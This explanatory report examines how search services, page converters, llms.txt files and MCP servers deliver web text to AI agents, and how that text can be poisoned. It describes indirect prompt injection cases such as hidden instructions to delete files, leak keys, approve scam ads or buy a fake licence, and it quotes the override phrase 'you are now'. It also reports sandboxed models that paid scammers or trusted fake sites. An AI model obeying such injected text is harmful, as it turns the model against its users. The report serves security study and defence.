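# Third-Party Content Feeds for AI Agents as a Supply Chain Risk

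## What content feeds for AI agents are, and why their text can cause actions

A content feed is a service or file that supplies web content in a form that suits AI agents, such as plain text instead of a laid-out page, or a few ranked passages instead of a list of links. Companies sell some feeds, open projects maintain others, and some website owners write their own. An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by calling tools, such as a web search or a command line. Because an agent acts on what it reads, anyone who can alter the text in a feed may be able to change what many agents do. Software has long had a similar problem, the supply chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by compromising something the target gets from a supplier.

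### How text reaches the model

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. On its own, the model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model a written description of each tool and the format for requesting it. When the model's output contains a request in that format, called a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

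At each step, the model can use only what fits in its context window, the most text it can process at once. *CausalArmor* (2026), a proposal for guarding agents against malicious text, writes the context at step t as C_t = (U, H_t, S_t). U is the user's request. H_t is material from the system's side, such as the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. S_t is the set of passages from outside, including web pages and search results. The paper also distinguishes privileged tools, which execute, write or send, from tools that only search or read. The risk is that a passage in S_t causes a privileged call that the user never wanted.

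The analyst's notation separates the three parts, but the model receives them as one sequence. Harnesses put markers between them, and developers train models to give the system's instructions more weight than a retrieved page, but these measures only make the model more likely to follow the system's instructions and can't guarantee that it will. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compared the problem with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the typed-in values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, argues that language models offer no such separation, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that a complete fix may therefore never come.

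A developer also cannot have the model disregard whatever it retrieves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that retrieved material has to influence the answer, or there is little reason to retrieve it. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) described the usual order of authority over an agent as developer first, then operator (whoever deploys it), then user, and finally the environment. According to Chu, most implementations undermine this order by returning tool results to the context without marking how far to trust them. Chu traced every tool-level attack in a collection of 116 papers to this fault. The mechanism is clear, but "every" should be read with some caution because a single person did the classification.

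### Orders and falsehoods

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that it follows them instead of its user's. The attacker doesn't need to interact with the agent directly, only to write a page, email or document that it later fetches. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to assess CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. With an agent, the damage can go further than a skewed answer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that a web agent can also navigate pages, select tools and make decisions based on what it has read.

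Text can cause harm without giving an agent instructions. For example, a tutorial might falsely state that a software library has moved to a new package name. An agent that relies on the tutorial would install the wrong package while trying to do what its user asked. "Poisoned content" is content that someone has altered or planted to cause harm, whether through instructions or false statements.

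Researchers have begun to study falsehoods separately from injected instructions. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) uses the term misinformation for cases where a misleading claim leads an agent to pick a malicious or impersonating tool, and reserves indirect prompt injection for embedded instructions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) added credible-looking but misleading documents, with no injected instructions, to the pool that research agents search. The agents could still reach false conclusions, even though their models, instructions and tools were unchanged.

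Text can also give an agent orders without saying anything false. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a seller who controls only the agent-readable text attached to its own product and cannot change any fact about the product. When that text carried directions for a GPT-5 assistant, simulated customers' acceptance of the product rose by 77.4 percentage points in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in two others. All the customers were language models, so the numbers may not carry over to people. Wang and colleagues concluded that permission to publish content gives nobody authority to direct the reader's agent, a principle that does not depend on the numbers.

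The defences that can work depend on the kind of text. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop the hidden line in the CV but not the false package name, because a false statement is data, and the agent is meant to use data. In recommendation tests in *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026), false claims containing no command steered agents about as often as embedded orders did (60.4% of the time against 66.0%).

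An AI model may act on a false claim even after giving it a low credibility rating. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five models with 196 made-up false notices about payments, login details and logistics. Each model first rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools. When models rated a notice three or lower, they still made the harmful tool call in 27% (Gemini-3.6-Flash) to 99% (Qwen3-14B) of cases. The models were partly obeying the user, who had asked for the action, and four of the five were small open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Warning Gemini in advance cut its harmful calls from 29% to 7% of all notices, but also cut its completion of legitimate requests from 89% to 48%.

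### The kinds of feed

Search and extraction services are the largest group. Tavily returns chunks of text that it has already scraped and ranked, with citations, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. Exa and Brave sell access to their own web indexes. Firecrawl and Jina Reader convert web pages to Markdown, a light plain-text format, and the conversion determines which text reaches the model. Parallel Web Systems offers a search service that Google Cloud's *Grounding with Parallel Web Search* describes as public web data "optimized for use by large language models". In October 2026, Parallel added a product that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions from the live web, with a citation for each, at $1 per 1,000 calls (Parallel, 2026). An agent that uses it receives an answer instead of a passage, and so leaves more of the judgement to the supplier.

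Documentation services such as Context7 and Context Hub provide up-to-date manuals for programming libraries, which change more often than developers retrain models. A coding agent looks up a library by name and gets back usage notes and sample code.

Website owners can also address agents directly. An llms.txt file is a Markdown file at the root of a website that describes the site to language models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, proposed the format in September 2024. The file opens with the name of the site or project and usually a short summary, followed by lists of links with a note on each. Some links can be marked as optional so that a model with limited context can skip them. The format has no mechanism for checking that the file matches the pages human visitors see. The market for preparing websites for agents is growing. On 2 December, Globes' *Ora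 raises $75m to redesign Internet for AI agents* (2026) described an Israeli company that makes businesses ready for agents without rebuilding their websites.

Some feeds carry licensed material from publishers. The Associated Press, for example, agreed in January 2025 to supply Google's Gemini app with a feed of current news. In an interview in LexisNexis' *Ex-Twitter CEO Parag Agrawal’s AI search startup Parallel raises $100 million*, Agrawal said that part of the money, raised in November 2025, would pay for deals with content owners. Other feeds carry unedited, unlicensed posts, such as those on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

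Many of these feeds reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools and data that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this protocol. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) observes that indirect prompt injection is especially dangerous in MCP because the protocol exists to bring outside tools and sources into the model's context. Whoever runs the server also supplies its tool descriptions, which blurs the division in *CausalArmor*, where such descriptions count as trusted. Chu lists hidden instructions in MCP tool descriptions among the known threats.

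### The size of the business

Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves, usually on the day they announce new funding. On 10 February 2026 Nebius (2026), an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, announced an agreement to buy Tavily. It said Tavily had more than one million developers as users and over three million monthly downloads of its software kit, and named IBM, Cohere and Groq among the customers. Nebius did not disclose the price, but the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported it as $275 million, rising to as much as $400 million if Tavily meets certain milestones, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure giant Nebius buys agentic search startup Tavily* (2026). Sacra calculates that the lower sum is roughly 98 times Tavily's 2025 revenue, which would put that revenue at only about $2.8 million despite heavy use by developers.

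SiliconANGLE's *Parag Agrawal’s startup raises $100M to build a parallel web* (2026) reported that Parallel raised $100 million on 28 April 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. The American Bazaar put Parallel's total funding at $230 million after that round and named Notion and the legal AI company Harvey among its customers. Exa raised $250 million on 20 May at a valuation of $2.2 billion. Bryk (2026), who runs Exa, said in *Exa raises $250M Series C to build the search engine for AIs* that more than 5,000 companies and 400,000 developers used the service, and that its crawlers tracked over 500 billion web addresses. Bryk also predicted that agents would search the web more than humans during 2026, though Exa sells searches to agents and so has a commercial interest in that forecast. In June, Kahn (2026) reported in *Seltz, a startup trying to reinvent web search for AI agents* that Seltz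 had raised $12.5 million in its first round.

### One request from start to finish

A developer asks a coding agent to add card payments to an online shop using a particular payment library. The harness sends the model this request, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and perhaps some of the shop's code. The library may have changed since the model was trained, so the model first outputs a tool call to search for how to create a charge with the current version.

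The harness passes the query to a search service. Some days earlier, the service's crawler fetched the library's documentation, written by technical writers at the payment company, and a tutorial by an independent programmer. The service stripped out the menus and layout, cut the remaining text into passages and stored them. Now it ranks the passages against the query and returns the best five. The harness pastes them into the context as the search result.

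The model uses those passages to work out the name of the package to install and the lines of code that use it. It then issues a second tool call, an installation command, which the harness runs on the developer's computer, with or without asking first. The command downloads the package from a package registry, a public store of reusable software. The model then writes the payment code and reports that the job is done.

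The payment company's writers and the tutorial's author wrote the text. The search service, the feed's provider, converted and delivered it. The model chose the actions, and the harness carried them out with the developer's permissions and possibly with access to the shop's payment keys. Every party did its work honestly. But the installation command came from a few words in one passage, and those words could have been wrong in the tutorial or altered in the provider's conversion or stored copy. In each case, the developer would have seen much the same thing on the screen, a notice that the agent had searched the web followed by working code.

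This arrangement is a supply chain because one supplier can serve many agents and may itself rely on another supplier. A customer may never have dealt with the supplier directly. Shi (2026) announced on 16 July, in *Expanding Choice in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, that Google had built Parallel's search into its platform for business agents, so developers there can use Parallel without leaving Google's tools. Bryk wrote that most of Exa's competitors wrap other companies' search engines. This is a rival's description, but if it is accurate, two feeds with different names may share a source. An error or attack at a shared supplier can reach customers who have nothing else in common.

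The second is that the user seldom sees the text that the provider delivered. A user who delegates the reading sees the result and perhaps a link to the original page, which may not match that text, so they can miss an odd address or a clumsy forgery that they might have noticed by reading it themselves. Ordinary records may not fill this gap. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that a simple log can show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, without showing whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

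## How a provider turns web pages into text for agents

A search provider takes a web page through six stages before an agent reads any of it: fetching, text extraction, storage, ranking, shortening and delivery. Services that only convert pages to text skip the ranking. In the payment library example, the independent programmer's tutorial starts as a web page with an author, a date and perhaps a comment section, and reaches the agent as a few paragraphs with a URL.

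### Fetching

The fetcher requests a web address and receives whatever the server sends, usually HTML, the code that describes a page. The publisher controls this response, as does any content delivery network (CDN) that serves the site's pages for the publisher. Visitors who can post comments control part of it. The encrypted connection lets the fetcher check that it has reached the right domain, but the check produces no proof that the provider could give a customer, so the customer has to trust the provider about where the text came from.

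*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) measured how the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI handle web pages. The researchers ran two websites, put unguessable codes in the pages, asked each service about the codes and compared the answers with their server logs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identified themselves. xAI's presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent requests from more than a thousand networks, so a website could not easily identify it. The study did not cover security and does not establish whether the fetchers properly check a site's identity.

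### Pages that differ for agents

A website that recognises an agent can send it a different page from the one a person would see. The website may have ordinary reasons for this, such as keeping out bots or saving them from loading a complicated layout, but the user can't see the difference.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) looked for such differences on the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2026. They fetched each page under 16 identities, changing only the visitor's declared name. Pages also change between visits as headlines and adverts rotate, so the researchers fetched each one three times as Chrome and counted only differences larger than this normal variation. This step reduced the share of sites flagged by chance from 7.2% to 0.9%.

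A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as a browser on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Most of the altered pages had little to do with AI, since an invented research bot also received them on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites sent agents, but not browsers, text addressed to AI systems. Two supplied documentation for coding agents, and one an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave agents a page that included a bank's sponsored text, while people and visitors calling themselves Google's crawler got the page without it.

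Text written for agents is more common in the open. About 17% of the sites that returned a page had an llms.txt file, and on about 70 distinct sites the file included instructions for models on how to describe the site, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend.

Sites can also recognise a company's fetcher by its network address, which outsiders can't imitate, so the survey would miss a page altered only for the genuine fetcher. The researchers partly tested this by using Anthropic's own fetcher to request 180 pages that sites had refused to give their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. The survey's refusal rates are therefore higher than a large company with known addresses would meet, and probably closer to what a small provider meets. Chen, Chen and Karray recommend that answer services also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's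 copy.

### Extracting the text

The converter turns HTML into plain text or Markdown. It removes the menus and layout, and with them many of the clues to who wrote what. A reader of the original page can see that a paragraph is in the comment section, but in the extracted text it may look like part of the article.

This step may keep text that a person can't see. A browser applies the page's styling, which can hide some text, but a simple converter just removes the markup and keeps the words without checking which ones would be displayed. Dropping all undisplayed text would also lose useful material, such as sections that open when a reader clicks on them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that about 87% of the injections it confirmed were invisible to people, but many of these were in technical parts of the server's response that a text converter would normally discard.

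The format of the text also affects how models respond. In the same study, 13 models each summarised pages containing 100 different injections, in four formats. They followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML and 0.2% with the server's full raw response. The paper's explanation is that markup helps a model recognise hidden text as out of place. However, HTML and raw responses were often too long for the smaller models, and 20% to 26% of runs in those formats ended in errors. The fourth format, a structured snapshot of the displayed page, is a better comparison because only 3.5% of its runs ended in errors. Models followed injections in 1.1% of snapshot runs, so plain text seems to carry more risk, although the snapshot may have left out some hidden text.

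Extraction can lose text that people see. None of the three services that Chen, Canini and colleagues tested returned text that a page loads through a script. If a software project displays a warning about a compromised package this way, an agent relying on one of these services will miss it. xAI's service read only the first half-megabyte of a page, without telling the user. OpenAI's rejected files labelled as Markdown, even when it had accepted the same bytes labelled as HTML.

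### Storing and indexing

The provider usually cuts the extracted text into passages and indexes them so that it can search them by wording or meaning. The cuts can separate an installation command from the sentence above it saying that the method is obsolete. The provider's staff can alter the stored text, and so can anyone who breaks into the store. The publisher can alter it indirectly by changing the page before the provider's next visit.

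*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes poisoning an index from placing instructions in a single prompt. Such instructions typically affect one session, while poisoned text stays in the index, may have no effect until a matching query arrives, and corrupts answers silently. The survey counts the indexing system for an organisation's private documents among the components that everything else depends on, and treats outside content as untrusted. A commercial feed resembles both, because its content comes from strangers but the customer has to rely on the provider's index.

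A provider may also use a stored copy of a page fetched for one customer to answer another. Chen, Canini and colleagues used two accounts, one after the other, to ask about the same page. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services all answered the second account from the copy fetched for the first.

### Ranking and shortening

The ranking stage takes a query and the stored passages and returns a short, ordered list. The provider decides what counts as a good match, and publishers can rewrite their pages to score better. The agent doesn't see the passages left off the list, so it can't know if any of them contradict the top result.

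Next, the provider or the agent's own software shortens the text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes how three open research systems do this. When they use search snippets, they receive about 25 words per page. When they use full pages, one system, STORM, cuts the combined text at 4,000 words, and another, Co-STORM, cuts it at 1,000. Cutting the text can remove a qualification, but it doesn't change the publisher's remaining words.

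Exa lets customers choose between a page's text, highlights and a summary, which requires an extra call to a language model for each page. The summary is harder to trace because the customer's agent reads sentences that the publisher never wrote and can't find them by searching the original. An instruction injected into the page could also influence the summarising model before the customer's agent receives anything.

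### Delivery to the harness

In the last stage, the provider sends the chosen text to the harness with whatever source information it has kept. Any reseller or MCP server between them can change both the text and the source information. The harness then determines how much of that information the model sees.

Providers differ in what they send. According to Firecrawl's *Verifying Freshness and Liveness*, the company's page-scraping service returns both the address the customer requested and the address the response came from, which may reveal a redirect. If the service uses a stored copy, it also reports when it saved that copy. Anthropic's service reports the exact text it retrieved and the retrieval time, but Chen, Canini and colleagues found no retrieval time in the replies from OpenAI, xAI or Google. None of the four showed the retrieval time to the end user.

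A page can influence an answer without being cited, so a list of citations may be an incomplete record of the pages an agent used. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* could record every page that the open research systems retrieved, but only the pages that OpenAI's and Google's products cited.

Even complete information of this kind is the provider's own account. A publisher's digital signature on the original page would not confirm that account, because the signature no longer matches the text after conversion.

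### Stored copies or live pages

Many providers answer from stored copies because this is faster. It can also be safer, because the provider can check a copy once, before any agent reads it, and a later attack on the live page does not reach agents until the provider fetches the page again.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses stored search results by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that this reduces exposure to injections on live pages, but that users should still treat the results as untrusted. The default switches to live results when a user gives Codex full access to the computer, so the agents with the fewest restrictions read the least controlled text. Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Codex gained an intermediate mode, which sends live search queries but opens only addresses that the server has approved.

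Some restrictions on live fetching are mainly meant to stop agents from leaking data. An injected instruction could tell an agent to request a web address containing a password, which would send the password to whoever runs that site. *Lockdown Mode* (Ciarla, 2026) announced a Firecrawl setting that uses only stored pages, so that no request leaves Firecrawl. OpenAI automatically fetches only addresses that an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found on the public web. Neither measure removes malicious instructions from the page itself, and OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that stored pages can still contain them.

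Stored copies also keep poisoned text in circulation after the publisher has removed it. Firecrawl reuses copies for up to two days by default, and its normal maximum is seven days. According to Exa's *Content Freshness*, Exa uses a stored copy whenever it has one, unless the customer sets an age limit. Even with a limit, Exa returns the old copy if it cannot fetch a newer version.

Chen, Canini and colleagues measured the delay by changing their own pages and asking the services about them again. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's fetcher collected the new version, about 60% of the follow-up answers still came from the old one. The team also asked questions about 90 frequently changing homepages, and 7% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than a week old.

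Websites can state how long others may reuse a copy of a page, but the services largely ignored these settings, so a publisher who deletes a malicious line has no reliable way to withdraw copies that still contain it. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic's service began to obey the setting that forbids storage on the researchers' test pages.

Stored copies can help or hinder an attacker, depending on when the feed refreshes them. Someone who controls a page for an hour gains nothing from a feed that keeps using a clean copy from the day before. But if the feed refreshes during that hour, the attacker's version may remain in use for a day or longer. Stored copies are safer only if the provider checks them and can remove them quickly once someone finds a problem.

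### Screening for injected instructions

Firecrawl's *What Is Prompt Injection?* (Nulty, September 2026) describes the company's screening classifier, a model trained to sort pages into suspicious and clean. Customers have to switch it on, and it works only when they ask Firecrawl to extract a page's content into structured fields. It doesn't run on search results. If it flags a page, the whole request fails and the customer gets no extracted content. Nulty also recommends precautions such as limiting the agent's tools and having a second model review what comes in.

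Weiss made a broader claim in *Tavily Announces Strategic Partnership with Pillar to Secure AI Web Access*, writing that combining Tavily's service with a security company's filters ensures that "only verified, high-quality, and structured data" reaches AI systems. Weiss thus promised protection against misinformation as well as injections. Misinformation is much harder to guard against, since a false package name can look exactly like a true one.

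Both accounts come from companies selling the service, and neither gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. There appears to be no published independent test of either filter. Zyte, another supplier, is more cautious. Its *The page your agent scrapes is now an attack surface* argues that a single input filter is not enough, and that developers should test an agent against attacks whenever they change it and keep monitoring it afterwards.

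### Why most alarms can be false

A filter's accuracy can be misleading when hostile pages are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, and that a filter catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a million pages, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean pages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
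| All pages | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or just under 1%. In general, the share of alarms that are right is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of pages that are hostile, s is the share of hostile pages that the filter catches, and f is the share of clean pages that it flags. Catching every hostile page would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be right, the filter could flag only about 1 clean page in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in the example. Real injections may also be rarer than the example assumes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* confirmed them on about 1 page in 124,000, though this is a lower bound.

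If the provider blocks every flagged page, it stops 99 of the 100 hostile pages but withholds 1% of the clean web. An agent that reads five clean pages per search then has about a 5% chance of losing at least one, if the errors are independent. The loss may be acceptable when other pages contain the same information, but it is more serious when the blocked page is the official manual and the agent uses an unofficial tutorial instead. The errors are also unlikely to be random, because security manuals and news reports quote phrases attackers use.

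Having people review the alarms avoids some of these losses but takes a lot of work. At one minute per page, checking 10,098 alarms would take 168 hours, and reviewers who had dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row might dismiss a real one too. Chen, Chen and Karray also had to sort through false alarms in their survey. A language model flagged text on 177 sites as written for AI systems, as sponsored or as containing instructions to AI, but most of it was block notices and sign-in prompts. After they reviewed the flagged text and other passages mentioning AI by hand, only the four sites described earlier remained.

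A narrower filter can produce far fewer false alarms. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known phrases and matched 20,350 pages. Reviewers confirmed injections on 9,676 of them, almost half, so the search wrongly flagged only about 1 in 112,000 clean pages. But a search for known phrases can miss instructions that are worded differently or written in another language.

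Another option is to run a second filter on the flagged pages. If it had the same error rates as the filter in the example and its errors were independent, about 98 hostile pages and 100 clean ones would remain, few enough for one person to check in an afternoon. In practice, if one filter wrongly flags a security manual, the other probably will too, so more clean pages would remain.

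## How much hostile text is on the pages that feeds draw from

Since late 2025, researchers and security companies have searched large collections of web pages for injected instructions. They found such instructions on a tiny share of pages, and many were jokes or attempts to keep bots away. An injection does harm only if an agent reads it, obeys it, and hurts someone as a result. Most of the evidence shows only that injections exist, although news coverage often treats it as proof of successful attacks.

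### Searches of the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* covers about half of the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes copies of much of the public web. The 9,676 pages with confirmed injections belonged to only 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website) out of 24.8 million, or about 1 in 87,000. Some hosts repeated the same text many times, so the number of pages is a poor measure of how many people are writing injections. Two hosts, for example, had the same request for a story on 1,463 pages.

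Website operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that people had posted on someone else's site, such as job advertisements. Fewer than 2% were in comments and similar user contributions, but these appeared on 81 hosts. User contributions matter for feeds because they let a stranger add text to a site that a provider may have good reason to trust.

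The researchers added more injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, then sorted the total of 15,387 by purpose. More than half contained instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, 3,100 to expose bots, and 1,500 to promote a product, person or source. Only 157 contained destructive commands, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. These groups overlap because one injection can have several purposes.

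Many of the injections had been online for a long time. Of the Common Crawl copies of these pages from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. But the researchers started from pages that still had one in October 2025, so they would have missed any that an attacker posted and removed before then. The search also did not cover text in images. Common Crawl lacks most pages behind a login, and its crawler would not receive text that a site sends only to particular agents.

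Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results in late April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It selected pages containing known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the text's purpose and whether it was out of place, and had people check the results. It found pranks, self-promotion, requests to add context to summaries and warnings to stay away. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and others aimed to delete files. Most appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

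Google repeated the search on several archives and found 32% more injections in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. A rise as small as the first could be chance, or one site owner copying a line onto a few more pages. Google also did not say whether it had adjusted for differences between the archives, so the figure is weak evidence of a trend.

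Text addressed to agents is much more common than injections. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, reported a scan of 217 million web responses by the security company Signals Corps. The scan found 7,959 sites with HTTP headers (technical lines that a server sends ahead of a page) aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found injections in the headers of 1,640 hosts, but the two results are not comparable because most of those hosts came from Censys and Shodan, and the researchers counted every match in a header as an injection.

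### What the average rate means for an agent

An agent that reads five pages per search, chosen at random from the crawl, would encounter a confirmed injection about once in 24,800 searches. In the study's plain-text tests, models followed 3.9% of injections, so the agent would follow one about once in 640,000 searches. A provider handling ten million such searches a day would deliver about 400 injections daily, and agents would follow about 16 of them, mostly by producing nonsense.

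Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. In six of the study's 5,200 runs, a model warned the user about the injection and still followed it.

Agents don't read pages at random, though. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, which search services probably return more often, so the rate on pages agents read could be lower. It could also be much higher for particular searches, because an attacker can write a page to rank well for a question developers often ask. None of these injection counts included false statements.

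### Cases from security companies

Three security companies have published individual cases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that Forcepoint found by searching for four common phrases. The injections included instructions to reveal a secret key, delete files and send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani did not report how many pages Forcepoint searched, so the ten cases can't show how common such pages are.

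Sewani thought shared wording across sites suggested organised tooling, but people copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern. Several of the ten look like jokes. One asks for a poem about corn, another asks for repeated mentions of cows, and a third is labelled "AI funnies" in the page's code. Sewani suggested the label was a disguise.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, contains clearer evidence of criminal intent. It describes a scam page selling military-style glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page also contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad reviewer.

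Unit 42 described 12 other cases and gave percentages for everything it had detected, but no total. The most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). It graded severity by the action requested, so an instruction to delete a database is "critical" even if no agent would carry it out. It also classed 37.8% of the delivery methods as visible text, whereas most injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* were invisible to people. If Unit 42's figure is more typical of malicious pages, a converter that removes hidden text would stop fewer attacks.

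Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (covered by Mascellino, 2026) describes the case closest to the payment library example. Scammers built a site that looked like documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords to rank well in searches about installing the library. Hidden text presented buying a $3 developer licence as a routine step in fixing an error, and the visible page offered the same fake licence to people. The scammers' GitHub account had ten repositories linking to this and similar sites.

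Zscaler tested the page with an agent that could browse the web and make payments, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Of the 26 models it tried, four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these aren't proof that any agent paid, because they were for larger amounts than this site requested and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier attacks.

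The other campaign Zscaler described used a fake site for DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models to treat the site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted it when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was given along with other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. A search service can therefore reduce this risk by also returning the official page, but it first has to know which page is official.

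The three companies' cases overlap, so adding their numbers would count some cases twice. Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list the $5,000 request, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site designed to make agents buy running shoes.

### Instructions in llms.txt files

An llms.txt file seems a natural place for an injection because it is written for language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), by Malte Ostendorff, is the most detailed study of what these files contain. Common Crawl requested llms.txt, or a longer version called llms-full.txt, from a large random sample of hosts it had recently reached without trouble, and from some hosts it already knew had the files. After discarding 14,191 empty responses, it analysed 584,107 files.

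Ostendorff searched the files for lists of phrases grouped into three classes. The search found mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 files (0.65%). Another 102 had promotional instructions, such as always recommending a product or never mentioning competitors. Ten matched the most severe class, and Ostendorff read each of them.

Six of the ten were false alarms. Three of these, two from a blog about how language models work and one from a software library's manual, quoted technical markers that chat software uses. The other three happened to contain the words "you are now".

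The remaining four were real injections:

- a clearly labelled trap set by a researcher who looks for security flaws in return for rewards
- a request that the reader become a catgirl
- a joke about poisoning crawler logs
- a file called "LLM Training Policy" that told the reader to act as a dog and fetch another file.

Ostendorff concluded that technically minded people had placed all four to make a point. The dog example still resembles a real attack in that an agent that obeyed it would load more text from an address its author controls.

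These counts are lower bounds. Ostendorff chose the phrases to avoid false alarms, so they miss an unknown number of instructions. The study also left out 519,484 responses that servers labelled as HTML, some of which may have been real llms.txt files. It covered only hosts that Common Crawl can reach, and a single crawl can't show whether injections are increasing.

False alarms, on the other hand, inflate the counts. The severe class shrank from ten files to four after the files were read, and Ostendorff reports no similar check of every file in the two larger classes. In a separate search for gambling spam, the word "slot" matched appointments, a football manager and a Danish castle. Refining that word list cut the share of matching files from 2.02% to 0.96%.

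On 13 October, Signals Corps reported a smaller scan that found two injection attempts in llms.txt files from 113,457 sites. That is about 1 in 57,000, compared with 1 in 146,000 for Common Crawl's four. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. Neither count includes links to packages or domains that nobody owns, which can be dangerous even without an injected instruction.

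Common Crawl's study also shows that a few companies produce most of this text. Templates accounted for 68% of the files. The website builder Wix produced 41%, and two of its templates accounted for 30.5%. Wix also adds a line pointing agents to a service they can call. If someone altered one of these templates, the same instruction could appear on tens of thousands of sites at once. The study found no sign that this had happened, but searching for individual hostile authors would understate the risk from a shared supplier.

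### How often agents fetch these files

Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* (2026) examined 137,210 domains belonging to users of the company's web analytics and found that 97% of their llms.txt files received no requests from people or bots in May 2026. About 28% of the domains had an llms.txt file, which is probably higher than the share across the whole web because these users tend to be more technical.

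The remaining 1,100 or so domains received about 22,000 requests. Bots made 96% of them, but many were checking websites for search ranking or cataloguing the sites' technology. AI tools made 19.5% of all requests, which is an upper limit on how often they used the files, since a program can download a file without a model acting on it.

This does not settle the risk for coding agents, which fetch documentation when a developer needs it. In June, an agent could still fetch a file that nobody opened in May and run an installation command from it. In the 97% figure, an abandoned blog counts as much as the manual for a popular library. Among the files that received requests, agents and their supporting services made 10.5% of the requests, compared with 3.6% for AI search and assistant bots combined. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, fetched llms.txt files more often than any of those bots.

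Ahrefs found no AI bots looking for llms.txt files that did not exist. The bots went to a file when a link, an index or a user pointed them to it. An attacker would therefore have to get an agent to follow a link, which was the purpose of the keywords and GitHub repositories in Zscaler's first campaign. Website records also don't count the agents that read a provider's stored copy.

### Customer reviews in website chatbots

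Strangers' text reaches models in ordinary use. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied plugins that add AI chatbots to websites. Many of these plugins automatically copy a site's text so that the chatbot can answer questions about the site. In a random sample of 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most widely used plugin, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages.

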